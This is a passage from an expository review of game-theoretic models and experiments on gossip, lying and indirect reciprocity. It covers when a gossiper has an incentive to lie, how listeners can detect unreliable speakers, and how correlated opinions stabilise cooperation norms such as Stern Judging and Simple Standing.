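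The model has three people: a gossiper (Alice), a receiver (Charlie) and a target (Bob). Bob either always cooperates or always defects. Alice knows which, but Charlie doesn't, and he believes whatever she tells him. Charlie and Bob then play a game once. Alice takes no part in it, but she has a stake in both players, so her payoff is

*E*_g = *V*_gr *E*_r + *V*_gt *E*_t.

Here *E*_r and *E*_t are the payoffs of the receiver and the target, and *V*_gr and *V*_gt are Alice's stakes in them. Write H for an honest report and D for a dishonest one. Honesty pays better if

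*V*_gr *E*_r(H) + *V*_gt *E*_t(H) > *V*_gr *E*_r(D) + *V*_gt *E*_t(D).

The helping game works like the donation game, with Charlie as donor and Bob as recipient. Suppose Bob is a cooperator. If Alice tells the truth, Charlie helps, so he loses *c* and Bob gains *b*. If she lies, Charlie refuses and both get nothing. The right-hand side is then zero, and Alice is honest if

*V*_gt *b* > *V*_gr *c*.

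If Bob is a defector, a lie gets him help, so the inequality reverses and Alice is honest if *V*_gr *c* > *V*_gt *b*. The next table gives her payoffs when the benefit is 5, the cost is 1 and her stake in Charlie is 0.2. Her stake in Bob is 0.5 if he is a friend and −0.5 if he is a rival.

| Bob is | Alice's payoff if she tells the truth | Alice's payoff if she lies | What she tells Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
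| A friend who cooperates | 2.3 | 0 | Bob is good (true) |
| A friend who defects | 0 | 2.3 | Bob is good (false) |
| A rival who cooperates | −2.7 | 0 | Bob is bad (false) |
| A rival who defects | 0 | −2.7 | Bob is bad (true) |

Alice praises her friend and condemns her rival, regardless of what they have done. Charlie can learn from her reports whom she likes, but not how those people behave. A single error rate would describe her reports poorly, because they are always right about a friend who cooperates and always wrong about a friend who defects.

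The helping game gives Alice little reason to be honest because Charlie has no use for the truth. He plays once, and helping costs him the same whoever Bob is. Indirect reciprocity changes this, because Charlie's own reputation depends on whom he helps. Suppose observers follow Stern Judging and know what Bob is really like, and their approval is worth 5 to Charlie later. If Bob is good, the truth leaves Charlie with 4 and a lie leaves him with nothing. If Bob is bad, the truth leaves Charlie with 5 and a lie leaves him with −1. Alice is then honest about Bob, whatever he is like, if

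−(4/5)*V*_gr < *V*_gt < (6/5)*V*_gr.

If her stake in Charlie is 0.2, she tells the truth about anyone in whom her stake is between −0.16 and 0.24. If it is 0.5, the range widens to between −0.4 and 0.6, so she will admit that her friend is a defector but still slander her rival. Charlie can therefore expect the truth from people who care about him and don't care much either way about the person they are discussing.

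### Other games and mistaken estimates

Wu and colleagues analyse three more games. In a stag hunt, two hunters catch a stag only if both cooperate, so a player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates. In a snowdrift game, one driver can leave the digging to the other, so a player does best by defecting if the other cooperates. In a punishment game, the receiver can pay *c* to impose a fine γ on the target. In the next table, *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation, *T* the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and *S* the payoff for cooperating with a defector.

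| Game and target | What the receiver does after an honest report | Effect of honesty | Alice is honest if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, cooperator | Cooperates | Both gain | *V*_gr(*R* − *T*) + *V*_gt(*R* − *S*) > 0 |
| Snowdrift, cooperator | Defects | Receiver gains, target loses | *V*_gr(*T* − *R*) > *V*_gt(*R* − *S*) |
| Helping, cooperator | Helps | Target gains, receiver loses | *V*_gt *b* > *V*_gr *c* |
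| Punishment, defector | Punishes | Both lose | *V*_gr *c* + *V*_gt γ < 0 |

In the last row, Alice wishes both men well and hides Bob's offence, because if Charlie knew the truth, he would pay to punish Bob, and Bob would be fined. The game ends after one round, so she has no reason to care whether Bob learns from the punishment.

Often Alice can decide whether to lie without knowing the exact payoffs. If honesty helps the people she wants to help and harms those she wants to harm, she should always be honest, and if it does the reverse, she should always lie. She has to weigh the amounts only when honesty has the effect she wants on one person but not on the other.

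This matching rule also explains what happens when Alice misjudges the situation. Wu and colleagues add random errors to her estimates of the payoffs, of her stakes, or of both. She then sometimes lies when honesty would benefit her more, or tells the truth when lying would, but mostly when the two options are worth nearly the same to her. In the example above, her payoff from praising her friend is 2.3 higher than from criticising him, so small misjudgements don't change what she says. These errors occur before she speaks, unlike the garbled retellings in the copying model, and they do little to make a committed liar honest.

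The few experiments that Wu and colleagues could compare with the model fit its predictions. The model's assumption that listeners believe everything they hear is harder to accept. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* gives it some support: 309 people in the Netherlands recorded gossip over ten days, and listeners overwhelmingly believed what they heard. But a listener who knows that Alice and Bob are friends can work out that she would praise him whether or not he deserved it, and ignore her praise. If enough listeners did this, she would gain nothing by lying about him.

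### Why anyone gossips at all

Wu and colleagues assume that Alice will say something. But gossip takes time and gives away useful information, so a person might do better to listen and keep quiet. Pan, Hsiao and colleagues (2024) propose in *Explaining the evolution of gossip* that gossiping benefits the gossiper because people behave better towards those who might talk about them.

The simulated players either gossip or don't, and follow one of six rules about cooperation. Some always cooperate, and some always defect. Virtuous players cooperate unless they expect the other player to defect, and exploitive players cooperate only with players they can't easily take advantage of. Opportunists cooperate with gossipers and defect against everyone else, while reverse opportunists do the opposite. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Players imitate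 neighbours who have higher payoffs.

*Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation*, a summary from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre, describes a simulation in which about 90% of players gossiped by the end. 78% cooperated, although 57% were exploitive and 18% were opportunists. Opportunists cooperated most of the time because most of the players they met were gossipers.

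Opportunists also made gossiping profitable. If 18% of the people Alice meets are opportunists, she gets 0.18 × 3 = 0.54 more per encounter by being a gossiper. More people then gossip, so reputations matter more and opportunists have more reason to protect theirs.

*The Role of Gossip in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Pan, 2021) uses an earlier version of the model, with 200 players who each have about 20 neighbours, to separate this effect from the value of the information. When Pan left out both kinds of opportunist, the information helped listeners and gossip still increased cooperation, but gossipers did no better than anyone else and made up about half the population. Their numbers fell sharply when gossiping carried a small payoff deduction. With opportunists included, the share of gossipers rose to about 90%, and many players kept gossiping even with a deduction.

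Opportunists also made beliefs less accurate by pretending to be virtuous in front of gossipers, yet cooperation still rose. Listeners knew less about how an opportunist would treat someone who didn't gossip, but almost everyone gossiped.

Accuracy still matters. In a separate experiment, Pan set the accuracy of players' beliefs directly. Almost nobody cooperated below a certain level of accuracy, and above it cooperation rose as beliefs became more accurate. Stanford University (2024) likewise reports the later team's finding that cooperation thrived only when gossip was accurate.

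Pan's players could spread inaccurate gossip without lying, because they talked about people they hardly knew. Each speaker stated a belief and how confident she was in it, on a scale up to 1. The listener gave the report a weight of

exp[5 × (confidence − 1)].

A report held with certainty gets full weight, one held with 50% confidence gets about 8%, and a blind guess among the six strategies gets less than 2%. When listeners gave all reports equal weight, their beliefs were less accurate than they were without gossip, cooperation fell, and gossipers and opportunists failed to spread.

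This protects listeners from honest guesses. A liar could get around it by sounding certain, but no one in Pan's model lies, and she leaves lying and exaggerated confidence to future work. The model therefore does more to explain why people gossip than why they gossip truthfully.

It does suggest one reason for honesty. An opportunist helps Alice because he expects her report to depend on how he treats her. Suppose a good report rather than a bad one is worth *g* to him, and what she says about him is true with probability *q*. Helping her raises his chance of a good report from 1 − *q* to *q*, so it pays only if

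*g*(2*q* − 1) > *c*.

If *g* is 3 and *c* is 1, Alice must be right more than two thirds of the time. If she condemned everyone, opportunists would have no reason to help her. Similarly, the psychologist Michele Gelfand, a member of the later team, told Stanford University that people known as gossipers benefit if they are also known to be accurate.

But this incentive covers only how people treat Alice herself. She could praise anyone who helps her, however badly he treats others, or threaten to slander anyone who refuses her a favour. Opportunists would still cooperate with her, and her listeners would be misled. The model also assumes that everyone knows who gossips, so nobody can gain the protection by merely seeming talkative. And it leaves out the dislike that gossips attract, although *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* notes that a reputation as a gossipmonger has several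 disadvantages.

### Judging the speaker

Listeners need a way to decide whom to believe when speakers may lie. In *A model for gossip-mediated evolution of altruism*, Seki and Nakamaru let listeners assess the gossip they hear. Many earlier models updated reputations as soon as a game ended, but theirs has gossip sessions between games, in which some players deliberately start false rumours. Each extra session can spread a lie further before anyone checks it against actual behaviour, which is probably why a moderate amount of gossip worked best when some players lied. Limiting gossip therefore protects listeners, but it also slows true warnings.

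Knowing how reliable a speaker is helps a listener decide how much weight to give their gossip. Suppose Charlie thinks there is an 80% chance that Bob is good, and Alice tells him that Bob is bad. If her reports are right 60% of the time, Charlie should lower his estimate to 73%. If they are right 90% of the time, he should lower it to 31%. If they are right half the time, he should keep it at 80%.

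To use this defence, Charlie has to learn how reliable Alice is by remembering her reports and later finding out whether they were true. Judging her by her conduct instead, as the CONDITIONAL_ADVISORs did, is easier but fails to detect slanderers who otherwise behave well.

A record of accurate reports is harder to fake, but by Wu and colleagues' reasoning, a liar could still exploit one. Alice has no strong feelings about most of the people she discusses, so she may be right about 90% of them. When she then slanders Bob, a rival, Charlie trusts this report as much as her others, and his confidence in Bob falls from 80% to 31%. But Alice would have condemned Bob whatever he had done, so Charlie should not have changed his mind at all. He can avoid this mistake only if he also knows how she feels about Bob.

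### Asking someone else, and forming bonds

Charlie could also ask a second person about Bob, or listen mainly to people he has a bond with. Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, tested both defences with 234 students in Budapest.

In each round, students played two separate Prisoner's Dilemmas with different partners. Each player earned 1,500 forints if both cooperated and 500 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2,000 and the cooperator earned nothing. After five rounds, students could also send each other happy, neutral or sad faces about other players, and they rated how much they trusted each player on a scale from 0 to 100.

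To give students a reason to lie, the team tied payments to these ratings. Each student had five rivals, and gained money for every point his average rating was above theirs and lost money for every point below. He could therefore profit from damaging a rival's reputation. The rate was 20 forints a point under high competition and 2 under low competition, so a student who finished 10 points ahead under high competition gained 200 forints.

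In the cross-checking condition, a student could ask for a second report about the same person. In the bonding condition, he could send a message back to the person who had just sent him one. In the control condition, the second message went to a new listener and could be about someone new.

| Condition | Average cooperation | Average trust rating | Share of chances to gossip that students used |
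|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 41.8% | 47.9 | 95.4% |
| Cross-checking | 30.9% | 37.5 | 74.1% |
| Bonding | 40.3% | 41.8 | 90.3% |

Neither defence raised cooperation, and cooperation was lowest with cross-checking. Samu and Takács ran only two sessions for each combination of defence and competition level, so differences between groups may account for part of the gap. But the students' messages suggest why cross-checking did not help. It removed the extra negativity towards rivals under low competition but not under high competition. It also made students more cautious about praising people they trusted, and those who asked for a second report often received one that contradicted the first.

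Contradictions are common even when most speakers are right. If two people each err independently 20% of the time, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. In the other 32% they disagree, and Charlie doesn't know whom to believe. When they agree, he will be wrong only about 6% of the time, so the check is useful if he can keep asking until he gets a clear answer. The students could ask only once, and asking used up a message that could have told them about another person.

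The benefit also depends on the sources being independent. If Alice has already told Dana that Bob is bad, Dana will honestly confirm the story, and Charlie will count one lie as two reports. A liar can defeat cross-checking by talking to more people first, or by having a friend back her up. Asking people from different circles would help, but they may know little about Bob.

Bonding had a narrower effect: positive messages raised trust in the person they described more than in the control condition, but students didn't act on their ratings any differently. Samu and Takács acknowledge that a chance to answer a message is a poor substitute for friendship. A stronger bond would give Alice a greater stake in Charlie, so she would be honest with him about more people. But she would still have a stake in a close friend or a bitter rival, and a liar who wanted Charlie's trust could form the bond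 on purpose.

The students also took speakers' reputations into account without being prompted. A negative message from someone with a bad reputation did little or no damage, while one from a well-regarded speaker did more. In every condition, students who had cooperated more in the past received more cooperation, despite their rivals' slander. Yet cooperation fell from 52.1% when gossip began to 29.6% in the last round. Samu and Takács conclude that reliable reputations were not enough to keep people cooperating in this game. Competition helped more, as students cooperated 43.7% of the time when it was high and 31.7% when it was low, even though high competition gave them more reason to slander each other.

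### Separate reputations for conduct and for gossip

Someone who catches Alice lying may stop believing her and may also refuse to help her. *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* (Testori et al., 2023) compares these responses in a simulation with 200 players, who start out cooperating about half the time. Players meet in random pairs. Each player raises a partner's score by 0.5 if the partner cooperates and lowers it by 0.5 if the partner defects, and players are more likely to cooperate with people who have higher scores. Each player then passes on two reports about earlier partners. Honest gossipers say what happened, while malicious ones say that everyone defected.

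Listeners respond in one of three ways. Some believe all gossip. Others keep a single reputation for each person, and raise the speaker's by 0.5 if they think she is honest or lower it by 0.5 if they think she is malicious. The rest keep two reputations for each person, one for how she acts and one for how reliably she gossips, and use the second only to decide how much weight to give her reports.

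| Listeners' response | Cooperation when gossip is honest | Cooperation when gossip is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Take gossip at face value | Stays near 50% | Collapses |
| Keep one reputation | Reaches 100% if they usually read motives correctly, collapses if they usually misread them | Collapses, or settles near 35% if they always think it honest |
| Keep two reputations | Stays near 50% | Stays near 50% if they always recognise it, collapses if they think it honest |

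Refusing to cooperate with unreliable gossipers backfires because players don't consider why someone refused. Suppose Alice helps Charlie and then gives him two malicious reports. He raises her score by 0.5 for the help and lowers it by 1 for the gossip, so her score falls by 0.5 even though she cooperated. He is then more likely to refuse her the next time they meet, and if he does, she marks him down as a defector. They stop cooperating even though neither has cheated the other in the game.

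Single-reputation listeners also go on believing the lies. They lower the target's score by 0.5 for every malicious report, even when they have recognised the speaker's motive. If they recognise it with probability ρ, the speaker's score changes on average by 0.5(1 − 2ρ), and the two changes together come to

0.5(1 − 2ρ) − 0.5 = −ρ.

Scores fall whenever listeners detect any malice. At ρ = 0, the speaker gains as much as the target loses, so cooperation survives only when everyone mistakes slander for honesty.

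Cooperation also collapses when listeners take malicious gossip at face value and punish nobody, which complicates the case against punishment, since belief in the lies may be enough to explain the collapse. Honest gossip provides a cleaner comparison because the reports are always true. Cooperation stays near 50% when listeners take these reports at face value, but falls to zero when they usually mistake honest speakers for malicious ones and punish them. The difference therefore comes from how listeners treat the speakers. Testori and colleagues don't report on listeners who both ignore a liar's reports and refuse to help her, which would completely separate the effect of punishment from the effect of believing lies.

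The 100% cooperation in the table should also be read with caution, because honest gossip can give a defector a good reputation. A player who defects and then gives two honest reports loses 0.5 in reputation for the defection and gains 1 for the gossip. Defectors can't spread by exploiting this in the model, because players respond to reputations and don't copy whoever earns more.

Testori and colleagues recommend a mixed rule, under which listeners cooperate more with speakers who seem honest, and stop believing those who seem malicious but do not refuse to help them. Listeners must keep two scores for each person and judge motives accurately, which the model assumes they do with a fixed probability. The simulated liars are unusually easy to spot because they condemn everyone. A liar who mixed slander with true reports could evade the rule.

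The rule also leaves lying cheap. In the helping game above, Alice gains 2.7 if Charlie believes her slander of a cooperative rival. If all she risks is being ignored, even a 10% chance that he believes her is worth 0.27, unless she also expects to need his trust later. A penalty would deter her, but only if it falls on liars more often than on honest people. Suppose Charlie withholds help worth 5 from anyone he thinks malicious, and reads motives correctly with probability ρ. He refuses a liar with probability ρ and an honest speaker with probability 1 − ρ, so the threat outweighs her gain from a lie he believes only if

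5(2ρ − 1) > 2.7.

A listener would have to be right at least 77% of the time, and at 77% he would still refuse help to nearly one honest speaker in four.

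## Whether cooperation needs agreement, truth or both

How hard listeners should try to catch liars depends on what kind of reputations cooperation requires. A lie that everyone believes may do little harm if people only need to agree about each other's reputations, but if reputations have to match conduct, it is worse than a lie that convinces only a few people.

People can agree about someone's reputation and still be wrong. In the table below, five people in each of two villages judge Bob, who helps others, and Leo, who never does.

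| Judge | Bob, eastern village | Leo, eastern village | Bob, western village | Leo, western village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | bad | good | good | bad |
| Charlie | bad | good | bad | bad |
| Dana | bad | good | good | good |
| Emma | bad | good | good | bad |
| Frank | bad | good | good | bad |

The eastern villagers all agree with each other, but they are wrong. In the western village, eight of the ten opinions are right, but two villagers chosen at random agree about a given man only 60% of the time.

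Observers who are highly accurate must also mostly agree. If two observers are each right about 95% of people, they disagree about 10% at most, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. Observers who mostly agree, however, can still be wrong about many people.

A donor cares whether acting differently would change what people think of her, so the useful measure of truth is how strongly her reputation depends on her conduct.

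### Measuring how far opinions go together

Murase and Hilbe describe a population's opinions with two numbers. The first, *h*, is the probability that one person thinks well of another. The second, *h*_G, is the probability that Charlie thinks Bob is good given that Alice does. From these follows *h*_B, the probability that Charlie thinks Bob is good given that Alice thinks he is bad. Alice is as likely to approve of Bob when Charlie doesn't as Charlie is when Alice doesn't, so

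*h*(1 − *h*_G) = (1 − *h*)*h*_B.

The probability that Alice and Charlie disagree about Bob is twice this quantity. Suppose *h* is 0.8. If their opinions are independent, *h*_G and *h*_B are also 0.8, and they disagree 32% of the time. If *h*_G is 0.95, *h*_B falls to 0.2 and they disagree 8% of the time. Alice can then guess Charlie's opinion of Bob quite well from her own.

Neither *h* nor *h*_G depends on who is right. In the eastern village, *h* is 0.5 and *h*_G is 1, and both would stay the same if everyone there were right about both men.

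### Why independent opinions are not enough

Murase and Hilbe prove that no norm with conditional help is stable when opinions are independent. They consider a large population that follows one norm and a newcomer, Alice, who may choose whom to help by any rule. She helps a share *p* of the people she meets. Charlie thinks no better of the people she helps than of the people she refuses, because her opinions are unrelated to his. So whatever rule she uses, she looks to him like someone who helps at random with probability *p*.

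Her chance of a good reputation with Charlie therefore changes in a straight line as *p* rises, and so does her payoff:

payoff = (*bP*_b − *c*)*p* + a constant.

Here *P*_b is how much helping, rather than refusing, raises Alice's chance of receiving help later. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so she does best either to help everyone or to help no one.

Suppose an act of help gives the recipient a benefit of 5 and costs the helper 1, and 2% of assessments are wrong. Under Simple Standing, *h* is 0.875 and *P*_b is 0.84, so each act of help brings the helper 4.2 in return. Alice earns 3.9 by helping everyone, while the others refuse one person in eight and earn 3.5. Under Stern Judging, *P*_b is zero because half of all observers approve of Alice whether she helps or refuses, so she earns the most by refusing everyone.

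The line is flat if *bP*_b equals *c*. This happens under the norm Generous Scoring, where observers approve of all help and forgive just enough refusals that the benefit gained by helping equals its cost. With a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and no errors, they forgive 80% of refusals. Every strategy then earns the same, so discriminators cannot drive out any rival.

The proof also works for opinions with more than two grades, but it assumes at most two strategies are present. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, found that discriminators and unconditional cooperators can coexist stably under private assessment. Murase and Hilbe leave open whether other strategies could break up such a mixture. Cooperation may therefore still be possible when opinions are independent, even though a population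 of discriminators alone is not stable.

### The condition for stability

Now suppose that opinions are correlated. Let *x* be Alice's net gain from helping Bob, rather than refusing him, when the observer thinks he is good, and *y* her net gain when the observer thinks he is bad. She knows only her own opinion of Bob. Discriminators are stable against people who choose whom to help by a different rule if

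*h*_G*x* + (1 − *h*_G)*y* > 0 and *h*_B*x* + (1 − *h*_B)*y* < 0.

In words, she should expect to gain by helping someone she considers good and to lose by helping someone she considers bad. If opinions are independent, *h*_G and *h*_B both equal *h*. The two expressions are then equal, so one cannot be positive while the other is negative.

Under Stern Judging, the condition simplifies to

*b*(1 − 2*u*_a)(2*h*_G − 1) > *c*,

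where *u*_a is the rate of assessment errors. The factor 1 − 2*u*_a measures truth: it is 1 if observers never misjudge a donor and 0 if they might as well toss a coin. The factor 2*h*_G − 1 measures agreement about the recipient. Because the two multiply, more agreement can make up for less truth, but if either factor is zero, no benefit is large enough. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, *h*_G must exceed 0.60 if 2% of judgements are wrong and 0.75 if 30% are wrong. If 40% are wrong, even complete agreement is not enough.

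The gossip model of Kawakatsu and colleagues is a special case. After a gossip duration of τ, Alice's and Charlie's opinions of Bob still go back to different observers with probability exp(−τ). If Alice thinks Bob is good, Charlie can think otherwise only if his opinion comes from a different observer who judged Bob to be bad. Hence

1 − *h*_G = (1 − *h*) exp(−τ).

Without gossip, *h*_G equals *h*, and with unlimited gossip *h*_G reaches 1. Murase and Hilbe assume that whatever aligns opinions leaves *h* unchanged. This holds for faithful gossip, but garbled or slanted gossip usually changes *h*, so the condition then needs another term for the effect of retelling on reputations.

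Under Simple Standing, discriminators are stable only when the benefit-to-cost ratio is between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit exists because observers never condemn help under this norm. If the benefit is large, Alice does better to help even people she considers bad, in case Charlie thinks they are good. The next table gives the ratios at which discriminators are stable when 2% of judgements are wrong.

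| *h*_G | Stern Judging | Simple Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | None | Does not occur |
| 0.70 | Above 2.60 | Does not occur |
| 0.90 | Above 1.30 | 1.16 to 1.23 |
| 0.95 | Above 1.16 | 1.10 to 1.45 |
| 0.98 | Above 1.09 | 1.06 to 2.08 |
| 1 | Above 1.04 | Above 1.04 |

### Cooperation among people who never talk

The independence result seems to conflict with work that finds stable cooperation without gossip. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, studied a large population in which everyone watches every encounter, makes independent errors in judging them, and keeps their judgments private. They tested which of the 16 norms that judge a donor by the act and the recipient's reputation could resist each of the other 15.

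Only Simple Standing, Shunning and a norm that condemns everybody can be stable. Shunning is stable in a narrow range of conditions and produces little cooperation. Under Simple Standing, people help each other almost all the time if errors are rare. When 10% of judgements are wrong, Simple Standing is stable if the benefit of help is 3 times its cost. Image Scoring can invade if the benefit is 1.1 times the cost or less, and people who approve of everyone can invade if it is 20 times or more.

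These private opinions are correlated because everyone has watched the same events. Suppose 1% of judgements are wrong. Under Simple Standing, Alice thinks badly of about 2% of people. In about half of these cases, she alone has made a mistake. In the other half, nearly everyone shares her view because the person refused to help someone whom others consider good. If Alice thinks Bob is bad, the chance that Charlie thinks well of him is therefore about 50%, compared with 98% for a randomly chosen person.

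Watching the same events can therefore partly replace gossip. Murase and Hilbe tested this with a norm halfway between Simple Standing and Stern Judging, under which observers approve of half the help given to bad people. The range of benefits at which discriminators were stable shrank as fewer people watched each encounter, and vanished as opinions became independent.

Under Stern Judging, watching together does not help, because every disagreement about a recipient becomes a disagreement about the donor. Both *h* and *h*_G settle at one half. But under Simple Standing, whenever a donor helps, old disagreements about that donor end.

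A smaller discrepancy concerns the upper limit for Simple Standing. For rare errors, Murase and Hilbe put it at a benefit of twice the cost, whereas Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find that the stable range widens as errors become rarer. The results differ because the two studies use different rivals. Murase and Hilbe's unconditional cooperator never refuses anyone. At an error rate of 1%, she helps the 2% of people whom discriminators refuse, and avoids the condemnation that discriminators suffer for about half of those refusals. She does better than discriminators if *b* exceeds 2*c*. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's rival means to approve of everyone but also makes mistakes, so she refuses 1% of people and suffers about as much condemnation as a discriminator does. Discriminators can therefore keep her from invading at much higher benefits.

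Simple Standing almost disappeared in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki explain that their own study instead tested whether an established norm can resist a rare rival. Hilbe and colleagues measured how much of the time a population follows a norm when chance and imitation can move it between strategies. Simple Standing can keep out a few defectors and still be unable to displace a population of them.

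### Graded scores

Observers can also correct their own mistakes by remembering more than one encounter. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) repeats the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues with scores from −5 to 5 instead of the labels "good" and "bad". An observer adds a point for conduct she approves of, subtracts one for conduct she condemns, and treats anyone at zero or above as good. If Bob has 4 points and Alice misreads one of his acts as bad, he drops to 3 and she still helps him.

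In the long run, L1, Consistent Standing and Staying each made up more than 80% of the population, and Judging made up almost 70%. With two labels, L1 reached only 30.0% and Staying only 24.4%. Cooperation stayed above 80% under the three most successful norms even when observers misread 10% of encounters.

Scores make observers' opinions more accurate, so observers agree more often. If two observers each misread 5% of encounters and judge people on a single encounter, each is wrong about 5% of people, and they disagree about 9.5%. If they instead go by the majority of five encounters, each is wrong about roughly 0.1% of people, and they disagree about 0.2%. The model uses a running score rather than a majority, but it reduces errors in the same way.

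Longer scales are not always better, because a defector with a high score can exploit people for some time before they notice. Scores also do little for Simple Standing, Stern Judging, L4 and L5, because defectors under these norms can raise their scores by refusing to help one another. Schmid and colleagues conclude that a norm must not be "gullible" in this way if information is private and noisy.

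These results are also consistent with the independence theorem, because nine in ten players see each encounter and their scores therefore rise and fall together. The successful norms do not keep out every rival. Once discriminators all think well of one another, they behave like unconditional cooperators, who can then spread by drift and leave the population vulnerable to defectors. The norms succeed in the simulations because they often spread through the population again after being displaced.

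| Study | Who sees each encounter | Rivals | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murase and Hilbe, independent opinions | One observer | Any strategy, while rare | Rivals must earn less | No norm with conditional help passes |
| Fujimoto and Ohtsuki | Everyone | 15 other norms, while rare | Rivals must earn less | Simple Standing passes within a range of benefits |
| Hilbe and colleagues | About 90% of players | ALLC and ALLD, in any number | Share in the long run | Only Consistent Standing exceeds 50% |
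| Schmid and colleagues | About 90% of players | ALLC and ALLD, in any number | Share in the long run | L1, Consistent Standing, Staying and Judging all exceed 50% |

In every case in the table where cooperation succeeds, observers watch many of the same events. None of the table's results involves gossip, so people can cooperate without it as long as something else correlates their opinions.

### Averaging private opinions

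A population can also form a shared reputation by pooling everyone's judgement. In *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (Mun, Le and Baek, 2024), opinions can take any value from 0 to 1, and donors give more help to people they rate more highly. After each period of observation, people replace their opinions with a weighted average of everyone's. Suppose three people rate Bob at 1 and a fourth, who misread him, rates him at 0.6. With equal weights, all four end up at 0.9. If each person gives half the weight to her own opinion and half to the average, the ratings become 0.95 and 0.75, and the gap halves again with each round.

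Averaging makes a population recover faster from errors that only some people have made. It can't correct an error that everyone shares, because everyone's ratings are already the same. If everyone rates everyone at *m* and sees every encounter, the next rating is 1 − *m* + *m*² under Simple Standing and *m*² + (1 − *m*)² under Stern Judging. Starting from 0.9, ratings rise slowly under Simple Standing, to 0.91 and then 0.92. Under Stern Judging they fall to 0.82, 0.70 and 0.58, and settle at one half, even though everyone agrees at every step.

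Mun and colleagues find that only L1, Simple Standing, L4 and Staying keep cooperation stable against errors in this model. Under all four, a good person who helps a bad one stays good.

Stern Judging's failure is surprising because it does so well in other models where everyone agrees. It seems to fail here because people share a graded rating rather than a simple verdict of good or bad. If everyone calls Bob good, Alice knows she should help him, but if everyone rates him at 0.9, she gives him nine tenths of full help, and observers treat this as slightly wrong. The formula for the next rating is the same as the one for agreement between independent observers, so a shared intermediate rating is no better a guide to what observers will approve of than independent opinions are.

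Averaging also weakens the population's defence against careless judges. Without averaging, people who judge others by a slightly different rule earn less than those who follow Simple Standing, but they earn the same when everyone acts on the average, because a few odd opinions hardly change it. People who help less than the norm requires still earn less. Poor judges, however, could slowly become common, much as honesty was gradually lost in the simulations by Számadó and colleagues, until shared reputations had little to do with conduct.

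### When the shared view has lost touch with conduct

Complete agreement leaves a lot of room for error. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculate when norms are stable in populations that always agree. For both Simple Standing and Stern Judging the condition is

*b*/*c* > 1/[(1 − 2*u*_a)(1 − *u*_e)(1 − *d*)],

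where *u*_e is the rate of failed actions and *d* is the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help, perhaps because the defector deceives them. If the benefit is 5 times the cost and the other two error rates are 0.02, discriminators remain stable until defectors can pass off about 79% of their refusals as help. But as *d* approaches 1, or *u*_a approaches one half, the required benefit grows without limit.

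Out-of-date reputations need not make cooperation harder. Kim and Murase show that if observers see only a tenth of all acts, the conditions for cooperation do not change, because each verdict then lasts ten times as long and matters ten times as much. But cooperation becomes harder if reputations are sometimes unavailable, so that people must treat some recipients as unknown. If they can identify reputations only half the time, the benefit must be at least twice the cost, even though nobody disagrees. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* contains a similar result for private opinions. The benefit must be larger if reputations respond only weakly to conduct, while missed encounters mainly affect how fast opinions settle.

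In the extreme case, a village tosses a coin in public after every act to decide whether the donor is good. Everyone agrees, so *h*_G is 1, but a donor is as likely to gain a good reputation by refusing as by helping. A defector earns *b*/2 and a discriminator earns (*b* − *c*)/2, so the defector does better however large the benefit. Long chains of garbled gossip and uniformly slanted gossip come close to this case if people act on what they have heard.

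A false opinion does less damage if people keep judging donors by what they do. Suppose everyone in the eastern village follows Stern Judging, and their only shared mistakes are thinking that Bob is bad and Leo is good. When Alice refuses to help Bob, everyone approves, so she still has a reason to follow the norm. Bob loses her help undeservedly, but the villagers all think well of him again once they see him help Dana, and they all think badly of Leo once they see him refuse to help Dana.

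In the western village, more people are right, but Charlie may refuse to help Bob before he has seen Bob help anyone. Most of the village would then condemn Charlie, and the disagreement would spread. So under this norm, a village that agrees on a mistake can recover more easily than one that is mostly right but divided, if its people keep watching how others behave. If the eastern villagers only talk, they will go on agreeing that Leo is good.

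## What people do when they pass on reputations

The models rest on assumptions about how often people misreport one another, in which direction, and why. Experimenters have measured some of this by having people play games for money and pass on comments about other players. In two of these experiments, a fifth to a quarter of all messages were false, yet players' trust stayed almost as high as it was when the information was accurate or there were fewer lies.

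### How much of a person's conduct a comment conveys

Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008), in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, recruited 132 first-semester biology students in Kiel and Vienna and divided them into groups of 12. The students played the donation game with a cost of €1.25 and a benefit of €2.00. Over the first six rounds they helped 59% of the time. Each student then read the full record of another player's six decisions and, with nothing to gain by lying, wrote a comment of up to 50 characters about that player.

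Authors rated their own comments from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). The rating rose by about 0.7 points for each time the player being described had helped, so the comments broadly matched what people had done. But readers, who rated the same comments later, missed some of the meaning. On average, they gave about 4.8 to a comment that its author rated 6, and about 3.0 to one that its author rated 2. The gap between the readers' ratings was only 45% as large as the gap between the authors' ratings. People use a seven-point scale differently, so they probably misunderstood each other less than this suggests.

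Each student then had three chances to help the same recipient. They saw the recipient's full record in one round, a single comment in another, and three comments by different authors in a third. The next table shows the share of donors who helped, estimated from the lines that Sommerfeld and colleagues fitted to the results.

| What the donor saw | Recipient who had helped once in six rounds | Recipient who had helped in all six |
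|---|---|---|
| Full record | 37% | 80% |
| One comment | 26% | 75% |
| Three comments | 16% | 84% |

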